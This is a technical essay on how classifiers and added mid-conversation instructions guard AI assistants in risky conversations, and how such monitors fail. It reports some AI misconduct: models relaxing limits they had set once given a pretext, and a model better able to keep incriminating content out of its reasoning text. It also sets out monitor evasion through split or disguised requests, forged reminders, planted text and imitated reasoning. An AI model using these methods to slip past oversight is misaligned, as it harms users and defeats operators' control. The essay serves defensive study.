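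They confirmed 80 risky conversations that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the model had offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. The three failures all involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user had written only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. The classifier had flagged 456 other conversations that the judge also considered risky. If all of those were real cases, it caught about 85% of the total.

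In one case the classifier missed, a user had explained a private code, with shapes for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, and later wrote only in the code. The classifier did not flag the later messages because they contained no words about suicide or injury. The model still offered help because its input included the explanation. Two layers protect a user better when they work from different information, because they are then less likely to miss the same message.

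Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them. Ash is also a specialised model, so a general assistant might compensate less often. The measure is fairly generous, since an answer counts as a success if it includes crisis resources. The researchers point out that hotline text is not the same as good care. An answer could include both a helpline number and a dangerous detail.

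The earlier comparison between blocking and adding instructions counted all 50 misses as harmful answers. If the model on its own handles 78% of them properly, as Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's longer conversations, the number of harmful answers falls to 11. At Ash's rate, it would be about 2. Both figures hold only if the missed conversations are no harder for the model than those in the tests.

**Silence as clearance.** A model that has learned to expect reminders might treat the absence of one as a sign that a check has found nothing wrong. This would not be irrational. With the error rates of the earlier example, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds that the conversation is risky by

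(1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.05

A request that the model would otherwise give a 50% chance of being dangerous would then have only about a 5% chance.

The calculation assumes that the monitor works as well on this conversation as it does on average. If the conversation falls in a blind spot, for example because it uses a private code, the lack of a warning is not evidence of safety. The user most needs the model to be careful in these conversations. Some users in the browser-extension study similarly misread "No issues detected" as evidence that there were no issues.

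There seems to be no published test of whether models reason this way. In a fairly simple one, an operator would take risky conversations that contain no reminder and have the model continue them under two system prompts, identical except that one explains that reminders may arrive. More harmful answers under that prompt would suggest that the model treats the absence of a reminder as a sign that the conversation has been checked and cleared. Another test could compare conversations in which reminders appeared and then stopped with conversations that never had any. Until there are results, an operator can state in the system prompt that the absence of a reminder does not mean anyone has checked the conversation, which Anthropic's paragraph on reminders does not say.

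### Finding the errors in operation

Users who appeal can reveal false alarms. The best public figures concern account bans, which are far more visible to users than an added instruction. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, though some appeals may concern earlier bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The error rate was about 0.4% if only the successful appellants were banned by mistake, but about 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts, if people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. Appeals alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

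Appeals are even less informative about added instructions, because users rarely know that instructions were added. Anthropic's support pages offer a form for appealing a ban and an email address for disputing a warning to the user, but list no procedure for disputing a reminder to Claude. OpenAI asks people to appeal a warning through a link in the email that announced it, so this process also depends on the user being notified.

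A user may notice a safety flag only through its side effects. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller written with Claude over more than six thousand messages. After the app summarized the older part of the chat, Claude could no longer look up earlier scenes and reported that the content was redacted. The chat turned out to have a safety flag that the app had not mentioned. It isn't known whether the flag was a mistake, but the writer could not have disputed it if the scenes had not gone missing.

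Users are even less likely to appeal a miss, since they get the answer they asked for. To find misses, people have to review conversations that raised no alarm, and random sampling is a slow way to do this. In the example of a million conversations, about 989,000 raise no alarm and only 50 of those are misses, so reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 on average to find one.

Stamatis and colleagues therefore used the language-model judge to choose which conversations the psychologists should read. In September, they sent a conversation for review if the classifier had not flagged it but the judge had in at least one of four runs. The psychologists could not keep up with that workload, so in December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four runs. None of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a failure of the whole system, which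 suggests that the stricter rule missed few, if any, such failures.

A judge may miss the same cases as the classifier, so the researchers also had psychologists review 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six conversations contained signs of suicide risk or self-injury, and the model had offered crisis resources in all of them. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Even with no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%. A small random sample is still worth reviewing because it can reveal common misses that every automatic check overlooks.

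Reviewers should also check a sample of the alarms to estimate how many are false. This takes less work, since most alarms are usually false, but reviewers don't always agree on which ones are. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its classifier's apparent errors and found that many of the supposedly safe prompts the classifier had flagged were debatable. It concludes that the real false-alarm rate is lower than the test scores indicate. However, the reviewers had built the classifier and knew what it had decided. Blind review avoids that problem. In the Ash study, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third settled the rest.

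To measure how false alarms affect conversations, the operator can add the real instruction to stored harmless conversations and compare copies with and without it, as in the compliance test. The conversations should resemble the monitor's actual false alarms, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a message from someone who is grieving. Reviewers can then count refusals, unnecessary questions, unwanted helpline numbers and remarks that treat the user as a suspect. If refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, with 500 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the increase would be about 3.3 percentage points.

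Adding the same instruction to risky conversations shows how often the model overrides correct alarms, which the operator can compare with how often it overrides false ones. In the example at the start, these rates were 10% and 80%. If the two rates are close together, the model isn't correcting the monitor, and the operator should make the instruction mandatory and work on reducing the monitor's false alarms.

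## Users who try to manipulate the monitor or the model

Users can also deliberately make the monitor or the model fail, and so can third parties, such as the owner of a web page that the assistant reads. The table lists four kinds of manipulation and the part of the system that fails in each.

| Manipulation | What fails | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the monitor quiet | The monitor, which raises no alarm | The model's own training and its standing instructions |
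| Talking the model out of a genuine instruction | The model | Limits that don't depend on who the user is, and a cap on repeated attempts |
| Forging an instruction | The channel, if the user can write in it | A rule that genuine reminders never loosen restrictions |
| Provoking alarms | The monitor, which reacts to bait | A mild response to each alarm |

### Keeping the monitor quiet

A user can try to hide a dangerous request by spreading it over many turns. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a decisive shift towards such attacks, in which no single message contains the harmful intent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) contrasts them with *direct harm*, where one message reveals the danger without any context. When a request is split up, the monitor has to infer the overall goal from the parts, and nobody can give it a complete list of harmful goals in advance.

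If the monitor doesn't flag a conversation, only the model's training and standing prompt protect against harm. In the weapons section of its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic gives Claude a rule that doesn't depend on an alarm. Claude should judge the cumulative output of the conversation instead of each turn alone, and stop if the whole amounts to a weapons design or an attack plan, even if each step seemed small and it helped with the earlier ones.

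The main defence is a monitor that reads the whole conversation. The language models that Albrethsen and colleagues tested did no better with the full history than with the last five turns, but a monitor designed for long conversations can do well. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler describe a detector that condenses each turn separately, compares the turns, and returns to the detailed text only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than that of the best competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, and half Claude's false-alarm rate.

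An operator's own tests should include conversations with harmless messages mixed in, because those messages lower any average score. In the harder part of the misuse benchmark, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the rest.

The monitor also needs to detect risk early, because an added instruction can't affect answers the user already has. When a user splits a harmful task into several requests and the assistant uses tools to carry them out, it typically does something harmful, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the last one. A monitor that checks the assistant's actions therefore has a chance to detect the risk before the task is complete.

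Some users disguise a request instead of dividing it. Testers found four methods that worked on every target question against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, after 27 hours each on average. They found only one against the newer exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. These counts are small but consistent with the vulnerability rates reported earlier. Disguise also makes the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore get a poor answer, though the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

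A monitor that is itself a language model can also be misled by the text it reads, but it can cover every turn without reading every kind of text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a coding assistant's riskier actions before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the actions. Anthropic removes the assistant's prose so that the assistant can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results because a third party may have planted text in them. Restoring both made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

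In an ordinary chat, the monitor has to read the user's messages even though the user may be trying to manipulate it. The operator can limit this risk by asking the monitor a narrow question and accepting only a fixed set of replies. Anthropic warns developers who use Claude Haiku 5.5 as a monitor that the model's own safety classifiers may block it from classifying a message. The developer's software should treat such a refusal as an alarm, or some of the worst messages could pass unchecked.

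### Persuading the model to disregard an instruction

Sometimes a user argues against an instruction that the software added after a correct alarm. The user may claim a profession or a harmless purpose, or say that the alarm was a mistake. Many people who say these things are telling the truth, so the model can't simply dismiss such claims.

The classifier for Claude Code shows how such a judgement can fail. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had tried to do more than the user wanted, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the sample was small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but interpreted the user's words as permitting more than they did. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. These users didn't need to deceive the classifier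 for it to make this mistake. A model that weighs a user's explanation after an alarm can make the same mistake, and a manipulative user will write an explanation that encourages it.

A limit on content is harder for a user to overcome by arguing than a judgement about the user. The weapons passage in the Opus 5 prompt limits content, on the grounds that a specification is the same whatever purpose the user gives for it. The model should therefore withhold the specification even if the user's explanation is true. This is too rigid for most subjects, but it suits the few details that the operator never wants the model to reveal.

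A persistent user also gets many chances. Suppose the model follows the instruction 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If the software stops the user after three attempts, the chance is about 27%. With a compliance rate of 99%, the figures are about 10% and 3%. Real attempts are not independent, since a user learns from each failure and a firm model may refuse every time, but the calculation shows why a cap on attempts is useful even when compliance is high.

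Claude Code stops the assistant and asks a person what to do after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. For chat, Anthropic advises developers to consider slowing down or banning users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. An operator could likewise switch from adding instructions to blocking after several alarms about malware. This would be a mistake for alarms about distress, because repeated alarms may mean that the user needs the conversation more.

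### Forging an instruction

If the operator's software appends an instruction to the user's message, the model receives both labelled as the user's text. A user who types the same instruction at the end of their message produces exactly the same tokens, so no amount of training could teach the model to tell the two cases apart.

The operator could put a secret code in the system prompt and repeat it in every genuine reminder, to help the model tell these from users' imitations. But the model has to read the code, so it might also reveal it, just as Claude's visible reasoning revealed the text of the long-conversation reminder. Using a new code for each conversation would limit the damage from a leak. The software can also strip imitation tags from the user's text if it recognises all the variants.

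**The rule that reminders only tighten.** Anthropic's partial answer avoids the question of who wrote the text. Under the rule in Anthropic's prompts, a genuine reminder never reduces Claude's restrictions and never asks Claude to act against its values. That leaves these cases:

| | Anthropic wrote it | The user wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It asks for less caution** | Never happens | Claude can reject it for its content |
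| **It asks for more caution** | Claude should follow it where relevant | Claude can't distinguish it from a genuine one |

The rule protects against forged messages that claim to lift a restriction, which are the most useful kind to a manipulative user, but only if Anthropic never makes an exception. Even one genuine reminder that loosened a restriction would make all the forged ones more believable.

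Developers who build on Claude can't assume that operator messages only tighten restrictions. Anthropic suggests also using mid-conversation system messages to grant standing permissions, such as letting the assistant start expensive automated work without asking each time. A genuine system message can therefore loosen a restriction, and the model has to rely on the system label to recognise it. Developers could still apply a tighten-only rule to any safety text that their software puts in user messages.

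A user who forges a request for more caution mostly makes their own answer worse. A third party could do more harm by planting the request in a document that someone else's assistant will read. The assistant might then refuse a harmless task or leave out a warning the user needed. More caution can make an answer less safe. For example, an instruction to avoid medical topics also suppresses advice to call an ambulance. The part of Anthropic's rule about values helps here, because Claude should judge a reminder by the effects of following it.

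McCauley and colleagues tested models against planted text, including text that tries to make a model refuse or skip a step. When text in a tool result conflicted with what the user wanted, the 32 model configurations followed the user's wishes 69.6% of the time on average. They were better at protecting information and refusing unauthorised actions than at preserving the user's task and the required form of the answer. The results for preserving the task also cover other interference, such as changing the subject, so they don't show how well models resist text meant to make them refuse or skip a step.

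**The model may mistake a genuine reminder for a forgery.** Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of tagged text in a user's message, but puts its own long-conversation reminder there. A user can exploit this by insisting that a real reminder is fake. Claude may also reach that conclusion on its own, as in the Codependent AI account, where it reportedly rejected a warning that didn't fit the conversation.

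Doubt about who wrote a reminder is usually a poor reason to ignore its request for caution. In the earlier example of a million conversations, there were about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one. If the model knows a reminder is genuine, following it is worthwhile when a dangerous answer does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needlessly cautious one. If there is an even chance that someone forged the reminder, and a forged one is no evidence of danger, the required ratio rises to about 22, which many safety instructions would still easily meet.

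### How models infer who is speaking

All this assumes that a model recognises the role labels in its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) tested whether models do this or infer roles from how the text sounds.

The researchers took web text that didn't resemble a conversation and put each passage under each of five labels (system, user, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool results). They then trained linear probes to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself.

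The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b. They measured it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The table shows the average probability that the probes gave to each text's original role:

| Labels in the input | The user's questions | The model's reasoning | The model's answers |
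| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 74% | 85% | 96% |
| None | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| Everything labelled "user" | 82% | 85% | 92% |

How the reasoning and answers in the last row were written affected the model's representation of them more than their labels did. Both were falsely labeled as user text, but the reasoning scored only 2% as user text and the answers 1%.

A larger test covered 200 real conversations and four open models. With the correct label, users' text scored between 84% and 99.7% as user text. When the same text was labeled as tool output, it still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. A prompt injection involves the same mismatch between label and style, since the command is in a web page but reads like something a user would write.

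The confusion also affects behaviour. In one attack, text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% after the researchers reworded it to remove the characteristic style. In 1,000 trials, they hid the same command in a web page and varied only the text around it. The model obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

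The finding about system text is the most relevant to instructions added after an alarm. The researchers inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly labelled, about 100 tokens into scrambled conversations that had no other labels. It registered as system text at only about 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning came close to 100%. This model seems to recognise system text mainly by its position. They tested only one model in this experiment and didn't measure whether it obeyed the misplaced prompt. A model trained on mid-conversation system messages may behave quite differently.

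The other probe measurements come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, though the imitation of reasoning also worked on closed models from OpenAI. A later write-up by the same researchers, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist this imitation. They seem to resist it by discounting text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, so they may still be relying on style. Such a model could also discount a genuine instruction written in an unusual tone.

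### Wording and channel for genuine instructions

If models partly recognise a source by its style, an added instruction should read like the rest of the operator's system prompt. "Leave out doses" fits that style. "Please don't tell me any doses" reads like a request from the user, and "The user seems upset, so I should leave out doses" reads like the model's own reasoning. The last might work well on some models, but it relies on the same confusion about sources that attackers exploit, and newer models may treat it as a forgery. These recommendations are inferences from the probe results, since Ye and colleagues didn't test safety instructions.

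An operator can also describe genuine notices in the standing system prompt, as Anthropic does when it names its six reminders. System text registered most strongly at the start of the input, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Publishing the names makes the notices easier to imitate, but this matters less if a notice can only tighten restrictions.

A recognisable style may improve compliance, but it can't prove who wrote an instruction, because anyone who has read a genuine notice can copy it. The operator needs a channel that the user can't write in. Ye and colleagues explain that companies sanitise any role marker a user types, for example by splitting it into ordinary characters, so it no longer works as a marker. This prevents a user who imitates the wording of a system message from also copying its label.

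The label helps only to the extent that the model acts on it, and training can improve this. Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of conflicting instructions, some of which involved human attackers. There is therefore good evidence for the separate channel as a defence, but an operator with a small open model may not get the same benefit.

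### Alarms provoked on purpose

A user might deliberately set off alarms to find the threshold, embarrass the operator with an absurd refusal, or waste reviewers' time. A third party might do so to make the assistant useless to someone else. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit false positives in safeguards to deny service to legitimate users.

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to summarise a web page where an attacker has hidden sentences about self-harm. A monitor that reads everything may flag distress, and the assistant may start asking the teacher how they feel. The monitor has detected the words correctly but attributed them to the wrong person. A monitor for distress should therefore read only the user's own messages, and a separate monitor should check tool results. Blocking the conversation would also do more damage than giving a cautious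 summary, which is only a nuisance, because the attacker wanted the conversation blocked.

Claude Code has a separate monitor of this kind. A probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before Claude reads them. If a text looks like an attempt to take control of Claude, the software adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The warning is about the text, so it gives Claude no reason to suspect the user. Someone who deliberately triggers the probe with their own web page mainly makes Claude distrust that page, though they could also plant text that triggers it on a competitor's page.

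Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that checks Claude's actions, but not for the probe. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' assistants and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. An attacker has to get past both the probe and the classifier, and the classifier never receives the planted text. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the result is usually just one retry, because Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for another way.

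Developers can build a similar screen with the small-model check of tool results described earlier. Anthropic advises them to check only whether planted instructions are present, not whether they would succeed, and to replace a suspicious result with an error or a stripped summary. It also recommends stating where outside text came from and encoding it as JSON, a data format that prevents quotation marks in the text from ending the quoted section early, so none of the text can be mistaken for something outside it.

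Anthropic gives no measurements for these steps. McCauley and colleagues tested a related step, a warning in the system prompt that tool results are untrusted. The warning helped some models, depending on how the planted instruction reached them. A possible reason, based on the role-confusion results, is that a clear boundary around a text doesn't change how the text sounds.

Planted text can also affect users after the conversation ends. If an operator lowers thresholds or restricts accounts after repeated alarms, a researcher who collects scam emails could lose access because of what the scammers wrote. The operator should record whether each alarm came from the user's words or from outside text, and count only alarms from the user's words against the user.

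Anthropic's warning against putting outside text in system messages follows from the ranking of roles, so it hardly needs experimental support, but it is easy to ignore by accident. An instruction that quotes the passage that raised the alarm puts that passage in the operator's channel. A system message that relays what a user types while Claude is working does the same with the user's words. After an alarm, that user may be the person the instruction is meant to restrain, so it is safer to leave their words in a user message.

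## Comparison with safety training inside the model

Safety training aims to make a model behave safely without added instructions. Such a model is harder to manipulate because users have no added instruction to forge or dispute, and it does less damage when the classifier misses a risk. Most operators can't do this training because they use a closed model through an interface that gives them no access to the weights. They can only add safeguards to the maker's training. Makers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can choose, for each safety rule, whether to train it into the weights, put it in the standing system prompt, or add it to the prompt only when the classifier detects risk.

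### How training teaches safety rules

Older training methods teach rules by example, so the assistant has to infer them from judgments about which answers are better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the assistant for answers that the second model scores highly. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, a model compares the answers using written principles.

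OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a reasoning model on the text of the rules:

1. OpenAI trains the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each sample request, it puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and has the model reason about them and answer. It then deletes the system prompts and keeps the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
3. It trains the model on this data. The model learns to recall the rules and apply them, although they are no longer in its input.
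4. In a round of reinforcement learning, another model with access to the rules scores the answers.

OpenAI thus puts rules in the prompt, as an operator does after an alarm, but only while it makes the training data.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks its o1 model which payment method to use for a pornographic website so that the police can't trace them. The question is in a simple letter-substitution code, and the user tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the question in its reasoning, checks it against OpenAI's rule on helping people break the law, and refuses. A monitor that couldn't decode the question would miss the request, but the model has to decode it to answer at all, and can then apply the rule.

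*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how researchers now use deliberative alignment on weaker open models. They give the rules and a request to a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, which writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then train the weaker model on both. Larger teachers produced safer examples, so the choice of teacher probably matters as well as the rules.

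Companies have also changed the behaviour they train for. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers instead of refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

### Speed, cost and ease of inspection

| | Instruction added after an alarm | In-model safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of change | Days, mostly for testing | Weeks or months |
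| Cost per answer | A monitor on all traffic, plus the extra text after an alarm | None, apart from any reasoning about the rules |
| Consistency | Depends on the monitor and the compliance rate | Covers every conversation, but can weaken in long ones |
| Effect on harmless users | Concentrated on people who get false alarms | Spread over everyone, and sometimes very small |
| Resistance to manipulation | A user can evade the monitor or dispute the instruction | A user can still argue with the model's own judgement |
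| Ease of inspection | The operator can read the text and test the model without it | Nobody can read a rule directly from the weights |

Anthropic's handling of questions about illegal drugs shows that a system prompt can be changed faster than a model can be retrained. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model gave specific guidance on drug use when it judged that the user would go ahead anyway. (Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.) Before the launch, Anthropic added a line to Fable's system prompt telling it to decline to give doses, timing and combinations, but still give information that could save a life. This significantly improved the answers to single messages. Anthropic planned to add this distinction to training later.

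Fable 5.1's safety training was less effective alone than with a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the claude.ai prompt. Claude Opus 5 reached 96.34% without a system prompt, and requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between the two models.

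Many operators also can't retrain the model. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who can't change the model's weights. A separate model assesses each request and either blocks it or puts a structured risk report in front of it. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in the paper's tests. Because every request that isn't blocked gets a report, the method is more like a system prompt that changes with each request than one that changes only when a classifier detects risk.

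Training requires less computation per answer. Once the rules are in the weights, the operator needs neither a monitor nor extra prompt text, although a model that reasons about its rules uses some tokens to do so. This advantage shrinks if operators want different rules. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) points out that covering every possible selection from *n* policies would take 2ⁿ separately trained models, or 1,024 for ten policies. It instead proposes a network that generates a small add-on to the weights for whichever policies the operator selects. A text instruction can cover any combination without new training, if the model follows it.

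An operator can read an added instruction, keep old versions and measure its effect by removing it. The operator knows what text the model received, though not what the model will do with it. For rules learned in training, the closest equivalent is the model's written reasoning, which may mention the rule it applied. This evidence may be getting weaker, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to write incriminating information there.

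### What one training update changed

The clearest published figures on training for conversations about distress come from OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card. It compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it on 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. A score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy:

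| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The share of failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test and about 95% on emotional reliance. OpenAI reports a smaller overall reduction, 65–80%, in answers that fell short of what it wanted.

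OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so a score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most users with signs of psychosis. Selecting such cases can also exaggerate an improvement. If a model fails at random in 10% of cases and the tester keeps only the failures, the same model will pass about 90% of them on a second try. This effect can't be the main explanation for the improvement here, because the August model still failed 73% of the mental health cases when OpenAI ran the finished test on it.

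A language model graded the answers against OpenAI's own policies, so the scores measure how well the tested model learned them, not whether users were better off. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that clinicians validated its areas of focus. The addendum doesn't explain how OpenAI changed the training, so the result can't be credited to a particular method.

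Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both new tests a regular part of its pre-release checks. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier versions on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. OpenAI ran its tests of challenging conversations without outside safeguards, so they measure the model itself. It also warns that policies, graders and test cases change over time, so a score from 2026 can't be compared with the 0.926 from 2025.

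Training can also improve resistance to manipulation. When known jailbreaks were inserted into requests about non-violent crime, the October 2025 update raised the share of safe responses from 92.6% to 95.7%. In tests with automatically generated attacks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override system or developer instructions. Training a model to protect these instructions also makes instructions added later more useful, because it is harder to persuade the model to ignore a genuine warning. But OpenAI's tests don't show how Astra responds to a safety instruction added after it has given several cooperative answers.

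A convincing pretext can still sway a model's trained judgement. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set in the same conversation. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as a violent extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise.

### Whether a model can track risk without a monitor

A classifier's warning adds little if the model already detects that a conversation has become risky. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 195 everyday conversations of three or four turns, most of which include photographs. The user always has a legitimate goal, and the danger comes from something earlier in the conversation. For example, someone prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it, without saying whether they have washed the board.

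Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk safely in 92.7% of these conversations, GPT-6 Sol in 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 55.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in 2.9%.

A high score could just mean that a model is cautious about anything involving raw chicken. The researchers therefore took 60 of the cases and wrote two versions of one earlier user message, one that kept the risk and one that removed it. They left the final request, the pictures and the assistant's previous answers unchanged. In one case the user wants to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Each model answered both versions three times, which gives 180 trials for each figure:

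| Model | Went ahead, risk present | Went ahead, risk cleared | *d*′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 2.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 2.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 2.18 |

All four models changed their advice because of one earlier message, so they were tracking the risk and not just reacting to the subject. The last column applies the measure that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for refusals, and counts every answer that didn't go ahead as caution. By this calculation, Opus 5.5 separated dangerous cases from safe ones better than GPT-6 Sol did. It was also more cautious overall, since it held back in 26.7% of the cases where the danger was gone, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6 Sol. (Some of these answers asked a question instead of objecting.)

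The previous answers explain only part of the result. In half of the pairs, the researchers replaced those answers with neutral acknowledgements, and removing the risk still raised the rate at which the models went ahead by 57 to 66 percentage points. Opus 5.5 classified all the answers, including its own. This may have influenced the comparison between models, but it is less likely to explain such large differences within each model.

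These conversations also show a gap in what a monitor can cover. Operators build monitors for known kinds of harm, such as spam or self-harm, and would probably never build one for chopping boards or low garages. A model that understands the situation can help with risks that nobody listed in advance.

We can conclude less about long or hostile conversations, because the cases had at most four turns and no user tried to hide anything. GPT-6 Sol also went ahead in about one risky trial in six, so even a strong model could benefit from a warning. The best warning in such cases may be one that supplies a missing fact. When Deng and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models they tested became safer, one by 30.6 percentage points. Merging all the user's messages into one request didn't help consistently. Together, these results suggest that models often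 failed to get the relevant fact from the picture, and that forgetting it between turns was a smaller problem.

### What a standing prompt added to Claude Fable 5

The reverse happened with Claude Fable 5, where training left a weakness and Anthropic used the system prompt to compensate for it. To test how Claude handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic has another Claude model play a user with a given personality, aims and tactics. The test counts the conversations in which Claude behaved appropriately throughout, because a harmless answer can still be inappropriate.

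| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from June 2026 and the others from September. The margins of error for Fable 5 are wide (14 points without the prompt and 6 with it), but the difference of 38 points is much larger than chance would explain. Without a prompt, Fable 5 scored 99.34% on single messages that suggested a risk. It was weak only in conversations of several turns, where an operator might expect a monitor to help.

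The earlier Mythos Preview had scored 70% without a prompt, so Anthropic called the result a regression. It says in its summary that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with this and some child safety problems. The published figures compare the whole prompt with no prompt, so they don't show how much of the 38 points came from the new lines and how much from existing safety text.

The prompt reduced some faults more than others. The core model had been suggesting substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and naming diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. The new text made both less frequent. It did less to reduce Claude's tendency to agree that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and Anthropic said it might address this through training. Fable 5.1 still had this tendency in September, and Anthropic extended the prompt again, with partial success. By then,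 the core model was suggesting substitutes less often.

These results are strong evidence that a prompt can change how a model handles distress. But the prompt was present from the first turn, as in the earlier comparison for Opus 5, so like that comparison, they don't directly test the effect of instructions added later.

The earlier estimate that about 11 of 50 missed conversations would go wrong used Sonnet 4.5's rate of 78%. At Fable 5's rate of 58% without a prompt, the estimate rises to about 21. Changes to Anthropic's test may account for some of the difference, but an operator who builds on Claude without the claude.ai prompt shouldn't assume that a newer model makes misses less serious.

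### How misses limit an added instruction

Suppose a model fails in 20% of risky conversations and an added instruction cuts this to 4%. If the monitor catches 80% of the risky conversations, the overall failure rate is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 3.2% + 4% = 7.2%

More than half of the remaining failures come from the fifth of conversations that the monitor missed. These may also be harder than average, because a risk that is difficult for the monitor to recognise may be difficult for the model too. If the model fails in 35% of them, the overall rate is

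0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 35% = 3.2% + 7% = 10.2%

An operator or a model maker could try to halve any of the three sources of failure:

| Improvement | Misses fail at 20% | Misses fail at 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| The monitor misses 10% instead of 20% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| The model fails at 2% with the instruction | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| The model fails half as often without the instruction | 5.2% | 6.7% |

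In both columns, the best result comes from making the model safer when it gets no instruction, which is what training does. Training could do slightly better than the calculation shows, because a better-trained model might also fail less often after an alarm. If the missed conversations are the hard ones, an operator who can't retrain the model gains more from a better monitor than from a better instruction.

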